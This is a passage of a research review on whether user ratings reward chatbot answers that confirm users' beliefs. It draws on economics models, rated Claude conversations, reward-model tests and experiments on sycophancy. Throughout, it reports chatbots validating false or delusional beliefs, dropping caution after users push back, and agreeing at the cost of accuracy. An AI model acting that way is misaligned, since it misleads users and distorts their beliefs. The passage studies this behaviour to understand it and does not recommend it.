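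Picking conversations at random would also have produced about 80% failures, because one of these models completed only 17% of its practice tasks in its first five days. Customers' thanks mostly failed to exclude failures rather than selecting for them. A stronger model would succeed more often, so failures would make up a smaller share of its lessons even if its customers were equally unable to tell whether it had succeeded. Kongsilp concludes that a verdict is worth learning from only where the user could check the result.

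*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay shoppers had given to product titles translated from English into Spanish. Shoppers could see the English title by moving the mouse over the translation, but many people who rely on a translation cannot judge it against the original. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same translations, their scores did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). For example, shoppers gave one star to a title for a packet of bean seeds that the experts rated 4.66 on average.

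The shoppers may have been rating the photograph, the product or their experience of buying it. The experts are an imperfect standard, though, because they barely agreed with one another on the star ratings. The training results are harder to dismiss. A translation model that Kreutzer and colleagues trained directly on the ratings did no better than one trained on the same ratings shuffled at random. With another method, the model earned higher predicted ratings but translated no better, because the reward model overrated translations with serious faults.

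Shoppers' behaviour proved more useful. When someone had searched in Spanish and then clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the translation model for using the words in that person's query. The share of a query's words that appeared in the translated title rose to 68%, compared with about 63% for the best models trained without this reward, and general translation quality improved slightly. Shoppers knew what they were looking for and what they called it, even if they could not necessarily judge a translation.

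### When people know that an answer is false

Warren and colleagues then told each participant whether the chatbot's answer had been correct, and asked for their impression again. The difference in impressions between right and wrong answers grew from 0.12 to 2.4 standard deviations, and the difference in trust grew from 0.08 to 1.9. This suggests that the differences were small at first because participants didn't know which answers were correct, rather than because they didn't care, and that ratings from informed users could be a good guide to the truth.

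Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) got a less encouraging result in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, a study of four experiments with 300 paid participants in all. Two of the experiments, with 151 people, used questions about events too recent for ChatGPT to know about. Participants saw two replies, one admitting that it might not know and one giving a confident answer. The instructions said that one reply acknowledged ignorance and the other gave false information, so participants could easily work out which was false. They chose the false reply in about 69% of 755 choices.

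In one of these two experiments, participants also had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen reply was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. This hardly changed their preference, and those who had picked the falsehood judged correctly 85% of the time, so confusion cannot explain most of the result. The other two experiments compared an ordinary reply with a version that crossed out its false statements and highlighted its true ones. Participants chose the unmarked version 60% of the time, and 51% when they had to answer a question about its accuracy afterwards. Yet participants in the two experiments on recent events gave average scores of 4.1 and 4.8 out of 5 for how important it was that ChatGPT provide only accurate information.

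Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who say they prefer healthy food and then eat junk. The choices participants were given may matter as much. Warren's participants compared a false answer with one they had just learned was correct, whereas here the only honest reply gave no answer. People may want the truth when it is available and still prefer an invented answer to none. If so, ratings could penalise a chatbot for admitting ignorance, even among users who would reward a correct answer.

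How far this applies to users is uncertain. The participants had not asked the questions, had no use for the answers, and earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work. Someone who needed to know the result of an election would have more reason to resent an invented one. But a real user would not have instructions warning that a reply was false, and so would have less reason to reject it. Users also rate one answer at a time, and may not click at all when a chatbot says it doesn't know. The experiments show that some people will choose a known falsehood when nothing depends on it, but not how often a user with something at stake would give one a thumbs-up. The researchers acknowledge that they could not study the people who give ChatGPT its feedback.

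## Why users might approve of what they already believe

Users who can't check an answer can still compare it with what they believed before they asked. Economists have two explanations of why newspaper readers like reports that agree with them, and both could apply to chatbot users. The first is that people want accurate information and treat agreement with their own beliefs as a sign that a source is good. The second is that people enjoy having their beliefs confirmed and will give up some accuracy for it.

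### Agreement as a sign of quality

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models readers who care only about accuracy but don't know how accurate a news outlet is. They infer that an outlet is more accurate when its reports fit what they already believe. This gives outlets a reason to slant the news towards their readers' beliefs, even though the slant can leave everyone in the market worse off.

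The same reasoning applies to a single answer from a chatbot. Suppose a user thinks there is a 0.8 probability that people use only 10% of their brains, and asks a chatbot whether this is true. The user also thinks the chatbot is right 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. The table gives the probability of each of the four possible outcomes from the user's point of view. The last column repeats the calculation for a user who thinks the chatbot is right 95% of the time.

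| | Chatbot thought right 80% of the time | Chatbot thought right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true, chatbot confirms it | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 |
| Claim false, chatbot confirms it | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
| Claim false, chatbot contradicts it | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 |
| Claim true, chatbot contradicts it | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
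| **Chance that a confirming answer is right** | 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94 | 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.01) = 0.99 |
| **Chance that a correcting answer is right** | 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.50 | 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04) = 0.83 |

In general, if *p* is the user's belief in the claim and *q* is how often they think the chatbot is right, Bayes' rule gives

chance that a confirming answer is right = *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

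chance that a correcting answer is right = (1 − *p*)*q* / ((1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*))

The user reasons correctly throughout. The claim is false and the correction is true, but the user has no way of knowing that. The correction still lowers the user's belief in the myth from 0.8 to 0.5, or to 0.17 if they think the chatbot is right 95% of the time. A user can therefore learn a lot from a correction and still be too unsure of it to click thumbs-up.

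The gap comes entirely from the prior belief. For a user with no view, *p* is 0.5 and cancels out of both formulas. If this user thinks the chatbot is right 80% of the time, they would give either answer a 0.8 chance of being right. A user who trusts the chatbot just as much but is 95% sure of the myth would give a confirming answer a 0.99 chance and a correcting answer a 0.17 chance.

Real users may trust a chatbot less than these examples assume. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) estimates that people judging news stories gave an AI's verdict about half the weight of their own first impression. If a belief of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) counts as one such impression, half its weight corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, or treating the chatbot as right 67% of the time. The user would then give a correcting answer only a 0.33 chance of being right. This conversion is rough because verdicts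 on news stories differ from answers to a user's own questions.

Users may also be judging the chatbot as a whole. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, give a formula for how readers should revise their opinion of a news outlet after one report. Suppose a user is 80% sure that a claim is true and thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be always right or right 60% of the time. The user would expect a perfect chatbot to confirm the claim with probability 0.8, and the weaker one to confirm it with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. A confirming answer therefore raises the user's probability that the chatbot is perfect from 0.50 to 0.59, while a correcting answer lowers it to 0.31.

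People seem to judge sources in roughly this way. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which participants revised their view of a speaker's reliability according to how expected the speaker's claim was. One unexpected claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. The speakers were human and the scenarios invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the source being a person.

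Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that outlets slant the news less when readers are more likely to learn the truth afterwards, and not at all when readers are certain to learn it. Gentzkow and colleagues suggest that this is why news about sport, weather and election results tends to be less biased than news about the effects of government spending. The inference account similarly implies a small gap for chatbot code that users can run and a larger one for chatbot claims they cannot check.

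### Enjoying confirmation

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers simply prefer news that is consistent with their beliefs. They represent the news as a number, such as the unemployment rate. An outlet sees the data and may add a slant before reporting it. Leaving aside the newspaper's price, a reader's satisfaction is

satisfaction = a constant − χ × slant² − φ × (report − belief)²

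The weight χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ measures how much they dislike reading something far from their belief. When φ is zero, the reader is purely rational, as in standard economics, and wants the data as they are. When φ is positive, the report they like most lies a fraction φ / (χ + φ) of the way from the data to their belief. For example, if unemployment is 6.3%, the reader believes it is 5.3%, and the two weights are equal, they would most like to read 5.8%.

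Even biased readers in this model want some accuracy, so they would not approve of just any flattering falsehood. But they dislike contrary news just as much when they are certain it is accurate.

Mullainathan and Shleifer support their assumption with psychological research showing that people seek out information that fits their beliefs, remember it better, and find contrary data less credible. The last finding would fit the inference account just as well, because even a reader who cares only about accuracy has reason to doubt a surprising report. Evidence about what people choose to read is ambiguous in the same way. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined studies that let people choose between information supporting their views and information challenging them, and found a moderate preference for supportive information (0.36 standard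 deviations). Some participants may have wanted reassurance, and others may have expected the supportive material to be better.

Some of the bias may come from how people test their beliefs, rather than from enjoyment or a judgment of quality. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) distinguishes a motivated form, in which people defend beliefs they want to keep, from an unmotivated form, which appears even when they have nothing at stake. In one task, participants try to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Many guess "successive even numbers" and test only sequences of that kind, so they never find out that the rule is broader, such as any three increasing numbers. A chatbot user could make a similar mistake by checking only whether an answer fits their theory, and not whether they would expect the same answer if the theory were false.

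Wanting something to be true can also change how people judge the evidence for it. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) models people as applying Bayes' rule but acting as if they had extra evidence for what they would like to believe. Thaler tested this with messages from which a Bayesian would have learned nothing about their source. American participants still judged messages favouring their own political party 9 percentage points more likely to be true. A user who sincerely clicks thumbs-up because a chatbot's answer seems accurate may therefore still be expressing what they would like to believe.

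Gentzkow and colleagues describe another reason people might prefer a source that agrees with them. A reader who wants a short verdict may choose an outlet that contradicts their view only when the evidence is strong, much as they would drop that view themselves only if they studied the evidence and found it strong. This could explain why users like a summary that selects facts from their point of view. It doesn't explain why they would approve of a false statement, which makes the summary less useful for any decision.

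### Predictions that separate the accounts

If users are making inferences, the gap between a confirming and a correcting answer should shrink as they trust the chatbot more. In the example, the gap falls from 0.44 at 80% trust to 0.16 at 95% and 0.04 at 99%. The gap need not shrink on the taste account, because users can be sure that a correction is true and still dislike it.

The gap in ratings may not shrink as smoothly as the gap in probabilities, because a thumbs rating is either up or down. Suppose users click thumbs-up only if they think an answer is at least 90% likely to be right. With trust at 95%, they consider the confirming answer 99% likely to be right and the correcting answer 83% likely, so only the confirming answer qualifies. With trust at 99%, both qualify and the difference in ratings disappears. So if a company made its chatbot somewhat more trusted and its ratings didn't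 change, it could not conclude that users merely enjoyed agreement.

Another problem with using trust as a test is that it may also affect taste. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, lists a credible source among the conditions that strengthen confirmation bias, along with firm commitment to a belief, ambiguous evidence and a personal motive. But *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) reports that people with more trust in institutions show weaker motivated reasoning. Trust in institutions is not the same as trust in a chatbot, but the two findings suggest that a smaller gap among trusting users would not by itself rule out taste.

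If users are making inferences, good evidence should also help corrections. Suppose the correcting answer includes a brain scan that the user considers ten times as likely to exist if the correction is right. With trust at 80%, the scan raises the odds that the correction is right from even to 10 to 1. That is a probability of 0.91, close to the 0.94 for a confirming answer without any evidence. On the taste account, the scan could convince the user but still annoy them. It could also change their taste if they soon come to think of the new belief as their own.

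The subject of the question also matters. Suppose one user is 80% sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, another is 80% sure that the diet they have followed for years prevents cancer, and both trust the chatbot equally. The inference account predicts the same gap for both users. The taste account predicts a larger gap for the dieter, who has more to lose from a correction. Nickerson accepts that a personal stake strengthens the bias but argues that some bias remains without one.

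The accounts differ most clearly about what happens when users suspect flattery. Suppose the first user thinks the chatbot automatically agrees with them half the time and otherwise gives an honest answer, which is right 80% of the time. The chance that a confirming answer is right then falls from 0.94 to 0.86. The chance that a correcting answer is right stays at 0.50, because the chatbot corrects the user only when it answers honestly. If the user thinks the chatbot always agrees, its agreement is no evidence, and their confidence in their belief stays at 0.8. A user who enjoys agreement might keep approving of confirming answers in both cases.

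Many users won't suspect that a chatbot leans towards their views. In a model from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), users who know how strong the lean is discount the chatbot's messages correctly on average, while those who underestimate it discount them too little. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how this error can build up over a conversation. A user who mistakes examples chosen to fit their belief for independent evidence grows more confident with each one, even if the belief is wrong and the user applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

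Ordinary data on what people read often fit both accounts, so Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, used a similar idea to separate them. They varied whether American voters learned that a newspaper had left out facts favourable to one party, and estimated that accuracy and confirmation mattered about equally to demand for its newsletter.

### Reasons to expect little bias

People often ask a chatbot a question because they have no view on the answer. Someone who wants to know the boiling point of acetone or the opening date of a museum probably has no belief to confirm, so neither account predicts a gap. They may still approve of false answers, but they would not tend to favour a popular error over its correction.

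Even users with a firm view may benefit more from correction than from agreement. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that, for someone making a decision, information has value only if it changes what they do. A person about to take antibiotics for a cold gains nothing practical from a chatbot's approval, but could save money and avoid side effects if the chatbot persuades them that the pills won't work. People also change their minds when corrected. In a fact-checking task from *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), where the AI was always right, participants' answers matched the AI's 63.3% of the time before they saw its answers and 80.0% afterwards. This shows that they accepted many corrections, but not that they would have given them a thumbs-up.

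Cheng and Reshidi (2026) show in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* that a surprising numerical estimate can even make a chatbot look more reliable. Suppose a user expects a town to have 50,000 inhabitants, and the chatbot has evidence pointing to 60,000. A chatbot with weak evidence should stay closer to 50,000 and might answer 55,000, while one with strong evidence might answer 59,000. Answers far from the user's expectation are therefore more typical of a well-informed chatbot. But with a yes-or-no question, like the one about the brain, a poorly informed chatbot more often contradicts a belief that is likely to be true.

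Cheng and Reshidi add that if users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, a less reliable chatbot risks being exposed as unreliable whenever it says something surprising. The company's best policy is then to move some answers towards what users believe, even if users don't reward agreement.

Users who can compare answers may also counteract the bias. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, model a judge who knows something about a subject and must choose between two chatbots, one that knows the answer and one that is guessing. If the judge picks at random whenever both answers seem plausible, the guesser does best with moderate answers that the judge is unlikely to reject. A judge who instead favours the more extreme answer can remove that advantage. In most thumbs ratings, the user has no second answer to favour. However, Hörner and Onuchic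 find that a single guesser facing a judge may sometimes move away from the judge's expectations too.

People say they value accuracy, although many participants studied by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues knowingly chose false replies. If the taste account is right, sincerely caring about accuracy would limit the bias, because users would resist pleasing but false answers. It would help much less if the inference account is right, because even a user who cares only about accuracy can doubt a correct answer, as did the user who gave a correct explanation of the brain only a 0.50 chance of being right.

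## Whether approval does favour answers that confirm beliefs

Both accounts of why people like agreement predict that users will tend to rate confirming answers above correcting ones. A direct test would need thumbs ratings from a live product, a record of what each user believed beforehand, and a check of each answer against the facts. The closest study has the ratings, but infers users' beliefs and the answers' accuracy from the text of the conversations.

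### Rated conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 563,612 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. They looked for conversations that could harm users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgment with the chatbot's, or taking over personal decisions that depend on their values. Only the first of these harms is about facts. A language model graded each conversation's potential to distort beliefs, using this scale.

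| Grade | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects the user's misunderstandings |
| Mild | Lets minor factual errors pass, such as a mistaken statistic |
| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs, fails to challenge misperceptions, or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or gives fabricated information |

The grade depends on what the chatbot did, so a conversation can count as severe even if the user was not persuaded. The researchers therefore also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief, such as acting on it.

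Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all rated conversations. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and also for the two other kinds of potential harm. It was also higher than the overall rate where users had visibly adopted a false belief, but substantially lower where they had visibly acted against their own values or taken on moral judgments that were not their own. Sharma and colleagues think the rate was lower in those cases because many of the users expressed regret. Unlike someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote, someone who now believes a false story does not know that something went wrong.

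Part of this contrast probably comes from how the researchers identified the cases. In a separate sample of such conversations, the signs they described of a new false belief included users thanking Claude or saying that everything now made sense. People who say such things are likely to give a thumbs-up anyway, and people who express regret are not.

The comparison also leaves out the most ordinary errors. A conversation in which the chatbot fails to correct a mistaken statistic is graded mild, and the researchers compared only moderate and severe conversations with the overall rate. A reply that went along with the myth that people use only 10% of their brains might be graded mild or moderate. The grading model was within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error can move a conversation from mild to moderate.

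The category includes much more than factual error. Sharma and colleagues studied it in 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, most of them unrated. When Claude distorted beliefs, it usually validated what the user already thought and seldom invented something. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, for example whether a partner was a narcissist. In other conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission. One group concerned checkable facts, including vaccine safety, the denial that HIV causes AIDS, and iridology, which claims to diagnose illness from the iris. In these, Claude often dropped its caution after the user pushed back. Sharma and colleagues give no separate positivity rate for this group.

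Timing could explain some of the difference in ratings. The average positivity rate rose from about 74% in the last three months of 2024 to about 83% from June to October 2025. Conversations with the potential for harm also became more common, especially from around June 2025. The researchers compared the positivity rate for these conversations with the rate for the whole period, not with the rate for other conversations from the same month. If all the flagged conversations had come from those five months in 2025, their rate would have been about three percentage points above the overall rate even if users had been indifferent to the distortion.

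The same monthly figures limit how much users can have disliked the flagged conversations. Their positivity rate was above 79.8%, and the rate for all conversations never exceeded 83.7% in any month. Timing could therefore hide a penalty of less than four percentage points, but not a larger one. Whether or not users liked having false beliefs validated, they gave these conversations few extra thumbs-downs, and a company could not have used thumbs-downs to find them.

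It is harder to show that validation caused the thumbs-ups. The researchers treated each rating as applying to the whole conversation, so a user could have received a false answer early and given a thumbs-up for something else later. Many of the severe conversations in the December sample ran to 30 exchanges or more, and users who disliked the replies may have left long before that, so that only satisfied users remained. No one observed how the same users would have rated a reply that corrected them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this last problem, and say only that users would be expected to rate these conversations lower if they noticed the distortion and disliked it.

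The same pattern appeared in every subject area, so the result is not simply due to people rating conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code. But within a subject, people who ask a chatbot to confirm a theory may differ from those who ask it an open question. In the December sample, most users in the flagged conversations actively sought validation. A person who asks for agreement and gets it might give a thumbs-up because the chatbot did what they asked, even if they would have accepted a correction.

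### Whether a reward model shares the preference

Companies that train on ratings use a reward model, which may or may not learn what users like about these conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They had a language model write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a harmful reply, for example by asking the chatbot to confirm a conspiracy theory or to make a decision for the user. They kept the 360 most likely to produce such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each conversation, and another model judged which responses gave the harmful reply it invited.

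The test, called best-of-N sampling, takes N of the responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose 30% of the responses support the distortion. If the scores are unrelated to whether a response supports it, 30% of the responses kept will support it, however large N is. If responses that support it always score higher than those that don't, the one kept will support it whenever at least one of the N does. With N at 8, that happens with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. If they always score lower, the response kept will almost never support it.

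As with the indifferent reward model, selecting the responses that the real one scored highest barely changed the share of distorting responses. Sharma and colleagues point out that raw user ratings would lead one to expect a stronger preference for such responses. Training the reward model for honesty may have offset what users liked, although the experiment did not test this. Even so, that training did not make the model reject distorting responses reliably.

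We can learn little about factual claims from this result, because the 360 conversations also covered moral judgments and personal decisions. In one example, a parent asked whether to give in to a toddler who was screaming because the television was off. Both responses advised holding firm, and the reward model gave a score of 1.25 to the one that issued instructions and 0.56 to the one that also deferred to the parent's judgment. A preference for confident advice is different from a preference for false claims, and averaging across all the conversations could hide a weak effect on false claims. The judging model was also unreliable, and sometimes classified two responses differently for no apparent reason.

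### Agreement in personal conflicts

Experiments can supply the missing comparison by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that agrees with them or one that doesn't. The largest differences in approval come from studies of personal conflicts, where there is usually no factually correct answer.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person who had posted about a dispute on a Reddit forum, where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

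The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing reply on each rating, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, reply warm or neutral in style | Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to ask it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
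| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |

The 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported the first and third experiments. The published version added the second, in which participants were told that a reply came from either a person or an AI. Participants thought less of the same words when they believed an AI had written them, but they still preferred the endorsing reply. Chance is an unlikely explanation because all three experiments had the same result.

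Tone is an unlikely explanation too. In the first experiment, the researchers varied how warm and human-like the replies were, separately from whether they endorsed the participant. A warm style did not significantly affect quality ratings, so participants were apparently responding to the endorsement itself.

Ratings of response quality are the closest of these measures to a thumbs rating, and they changed less than participants' views of themselves. In the live chats, endorsement raised quality ratings by 9%. This difference could still matter in training, because a reward model learns from many ratings and can learn a small difference if it is consistent.

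However, being told that you behaved well is different from being told that your facts are right. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says they think they did something wrong and is told that they did what was right for them. This reply is pleasant to hear because it contradicts the user's stated belief. People seldom have that kind of personal stake in a belief about the brain or the boiling point of acetone. If people mainly enjoy approval of themselves, they would favour confirming answers about facts less than these experiments suggest.

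Some participants seemed to treat agreement as evidence of quality, as the inference account predicts. They often described the endorsing chatbot as objective, fair or honest. People could judge factual answers the same way, but participants may also have used these words to justify a reply they had simply enjoyed.

The experiments did not include a neutral reply, so they do not show whether people liked the endorsement or disliked the criticism. Cheng and colleagues tried some neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. If people mainly dislike criticism, a company could avoid lower ratings by having its chatbot give the facts without judging the person who had them wrong.

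### Agreement about politics and policy

Political conversations are closer to factual questions, because people who disagree about gun control also disagree about what it does. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), participants talked to chatbots instructed either to validate their political views or to question them. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to talk to them more often. They also considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased.

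Hedrih (2026) summarises the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o or, in a control group, cats and dogs. In the second, 1,019 participants discussed abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with GPT-5. The third had 1,183 participants and added Claude and Gemini. The preference for agreement therefore held for more than one company's models and more than one political subject.

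The third experiment also tested facts and validation separately, with some chatbots presenting facts on one side of the issue and others simply agreeing or disagreeing with the participant. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in participants' attitudes and certainty, and validation for most of their enjoyment. If thumbs ratings mainly reflect enjoyment, users may be rewarding the friendly agreement that accompanies a claim more than the claim itself. A chatbot could then correct a false belief without losing many thumbs-ups, provided it acknowledged what was reasonable in the user's question.

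Bias is harder to deal with in this way, because calling a chatbot biased is a judgment about its accuracy. Participants were partly right, since the chatbot instructed to challenge whatever they believed was one-sided. But they did not notice that the chatbot instructed to agree with them was one-sided too. A user who applied this double standard to factual answers would distrust corrections and accept confirming answers without question.

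A fairer comparison would use a chatbot that disagrees only when it has reason to. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree even if that meant being inaccurate, and gave the fourth no special instructions. They randomly assigned each of 200 people to one version and had them discuss social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with it.

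They also tested each version on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often each version still gave the right answer at the end. All four did about equally well on a separate knowledge test without such pressure, so the differences in the table reflect how easily each version gave way rather than gaps in knowledge.

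| Version of the chatbot | Correct answers after pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Gently supportive | 44.7% |
| Agrees at any cost | 8.7% |

People rated the accuracy-first version lowest. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the version without instructions, and its trust score was 3.73, against 4.26. People also found it less respectful than any of the others, despite its instructions not to be harsh. But the most agreeable version did not get measurably better ratings than the one without instructions, and its extra agreement sharply reduced its accuracy under pressure.

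One possible reason is that the ordinary chatbot was already agreeable. On three tests, it adopted the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from a neutral chatbot. Satisfaction was also already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. Approval may therefore fall when a company makes its chatbot less agreeable, but rise little when the company makes it more agreeable. In that case, ratings would do more to discourage companies from reducing sycophancy than to encourage them to increase it.

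It is unclear whether any of this applies to factual claims. Participants discussed policies on which reasonable people disagree, and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a different task from the one people rated. The study therefore doesn't show people choosing a false answer over a true one. The instructions changed both the chatbot's manner and its readiness to agree, and the researchers say they cannot tell which change people disliked. Cheng and colleagues' result on warmth makes manner a less likely explanation, but the replies in their study concerned personal conflicts.

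Flattery can also reduce approval if it is too obvious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) assigned 224 people to chatbots that were either complimentary or neutral and either adapted their position to the user's or kept their own. Adapting made neutral chatbots seem more trustworthy and authentic, but made complimentary ones seem less so, as the inference account predicts when users suspect flattery. Chatbots that agreed without appearing to flatter did best, and they are also the hardest for users to recognise as sycophantic.

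### Questions with a right answer

Studies of factual questions give a more mixed picture. The best known concerns paid raters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of responses from a set of human preferences that Anthropic had published. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices:

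chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*)

Here *s* is the sum of the features' weights, with each weight counted as positive if A has more of the feature, negative if B does, and zero if they are equal. A weight of 0.2 on matching the user's views would mean that raters would choose the matching response 55% of the time if the two were otherwise equal. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive of the 23 features.

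The condition that responses are otherwise equal matters because a false answer that confirms a belief and a true answer that corrects it also differ in truthfulness. If truthfulness also had a weight of 0.2, the two effects would cancel out and raters would choose each answer half the time. If its weight were 0.4, they would choose the correction 55% of the time. These weights are invented to illustrate how raters can be biased towards agreement and still prefer the truth when the two conflict.

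The researchers also tested this conflict directly, by comparing responses that confirmed a user's mistaken belief with ones that corrected it. People tended to prefer the truthful response, but they sometimes chose a well-written one that confirmed the mistake. Reward models did the same. This test is stronger evidence about factual claims than any of the experiments on conflicts or politics.

Thumbs ratings could still give a worse result, because these raters saw the confirming answer and the correction side by side and did not necessarily share the user's mistaken belief.

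Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, observed people who did hold the beliefs in question. Twenty-four novices worked on technical problems in machine learning with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. They rated both equally highly for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. Most noticed no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed only small differences, which they attributed to things like formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations.

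If people in general strongly preferred answers that confirm their factual beliefs, the more sycophantic chatbot should have scored higher, but the two were rated equally. With so few participants, though, a modest preference could easily have gone undetected. The equal ratings are still somewhat concerning, because the less sycophantic chatbot was not rated higher for challenging people's mistakes. A reward model trained on these ratings would therefore not learn to favour it.

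One participant's rating shows how a correction can lose approval. The participant had proposed a mistaken theory about why a model was performing badly. The less sycophantic chatbot disagreed and blamed overfitting, meaning that the model had matched its training data too closely to work well on new data. The participant later gave the chatbot a low score for reliability because they still thought it was wrong. The inference account can explain this score even if the participant didn't mind being contradicted.

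The clearest evidence against a preference for confirming answers comes from *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024). Carro asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. For each question, they wrote down their own answer, consulted a chatbot, and gave a final answer. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever the user had said. Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

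Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeing version. Even among 16 people who followed the agreeing version throughout and never learned the correct answers, 15 said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them.

Carro showed half the participants in each group the correct answer after each question, to find out whether they distrusted the agreement itself or only the errors it led to. Seeing the answers made only a small difference. With about 25 people in each condition, 13 of those who saw the answers followed the agreeing chatbot throughout, compared with 16 of those who didn't see them.

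The evidence from their reported trust is less clear. Trust fell significantly among people who saw the correct answers (p = 0.0016), but not among those who didn't see them (p = 0.26). Carro concludes that people distrusted the chatbot whether or not they could check its answers. The comments and behaviour support this, but the trust scores support it only for those who saw the correct answers. A non-significant result in a group of 25 doesn't prove that their trust stayed the same, and only a direct comparison of the two groups could show that seeing the answers mattered.

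Carro's participants had a practical reason to dislike agreement. They were unsure of the answer and wanted help, and a chatbot that repeats a user's guess doesn't provide it. By contrast, a user who firmly believes a myth and mentions it in passing isn't looking for help with it, and may not notice that the chatbot's reply treats the myth as true.

The agreeing chatbot was also much more obviously sycophantic than a commercial product would be. Carro calls its behaviour highly exaggerated and says it is difficult to know whether people objected to its tone or to what it told them. Carro also excluded 70 other participants, some because they had not followed the instructions and some because the chatbot had given accurate answers when it was supposed to agree. Excluding the second group removed cases where the sycophancy was less consistent and so harder to notice.

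Despite these limits, Carro's results make it unlikely that people simply approve of any chatbot that agrees with them about facts. They fit Sun's finding that people distrust agreement when it looks like flattery. They contrast with Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' earlier experiments, in which participants knowingly chose false replies over admissions of ignorance. Carro's participants could rely on their own judgment instead, which was no worse than the agreeing chatbot's answers.

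People can also accept corrections on subjects they care about. Cheng and colleagues cite *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) as evidence that chatbots can be persuasive. People often hold these false beliefs firmly, so if a conversation can durably weaken them, users do not reject every correction.

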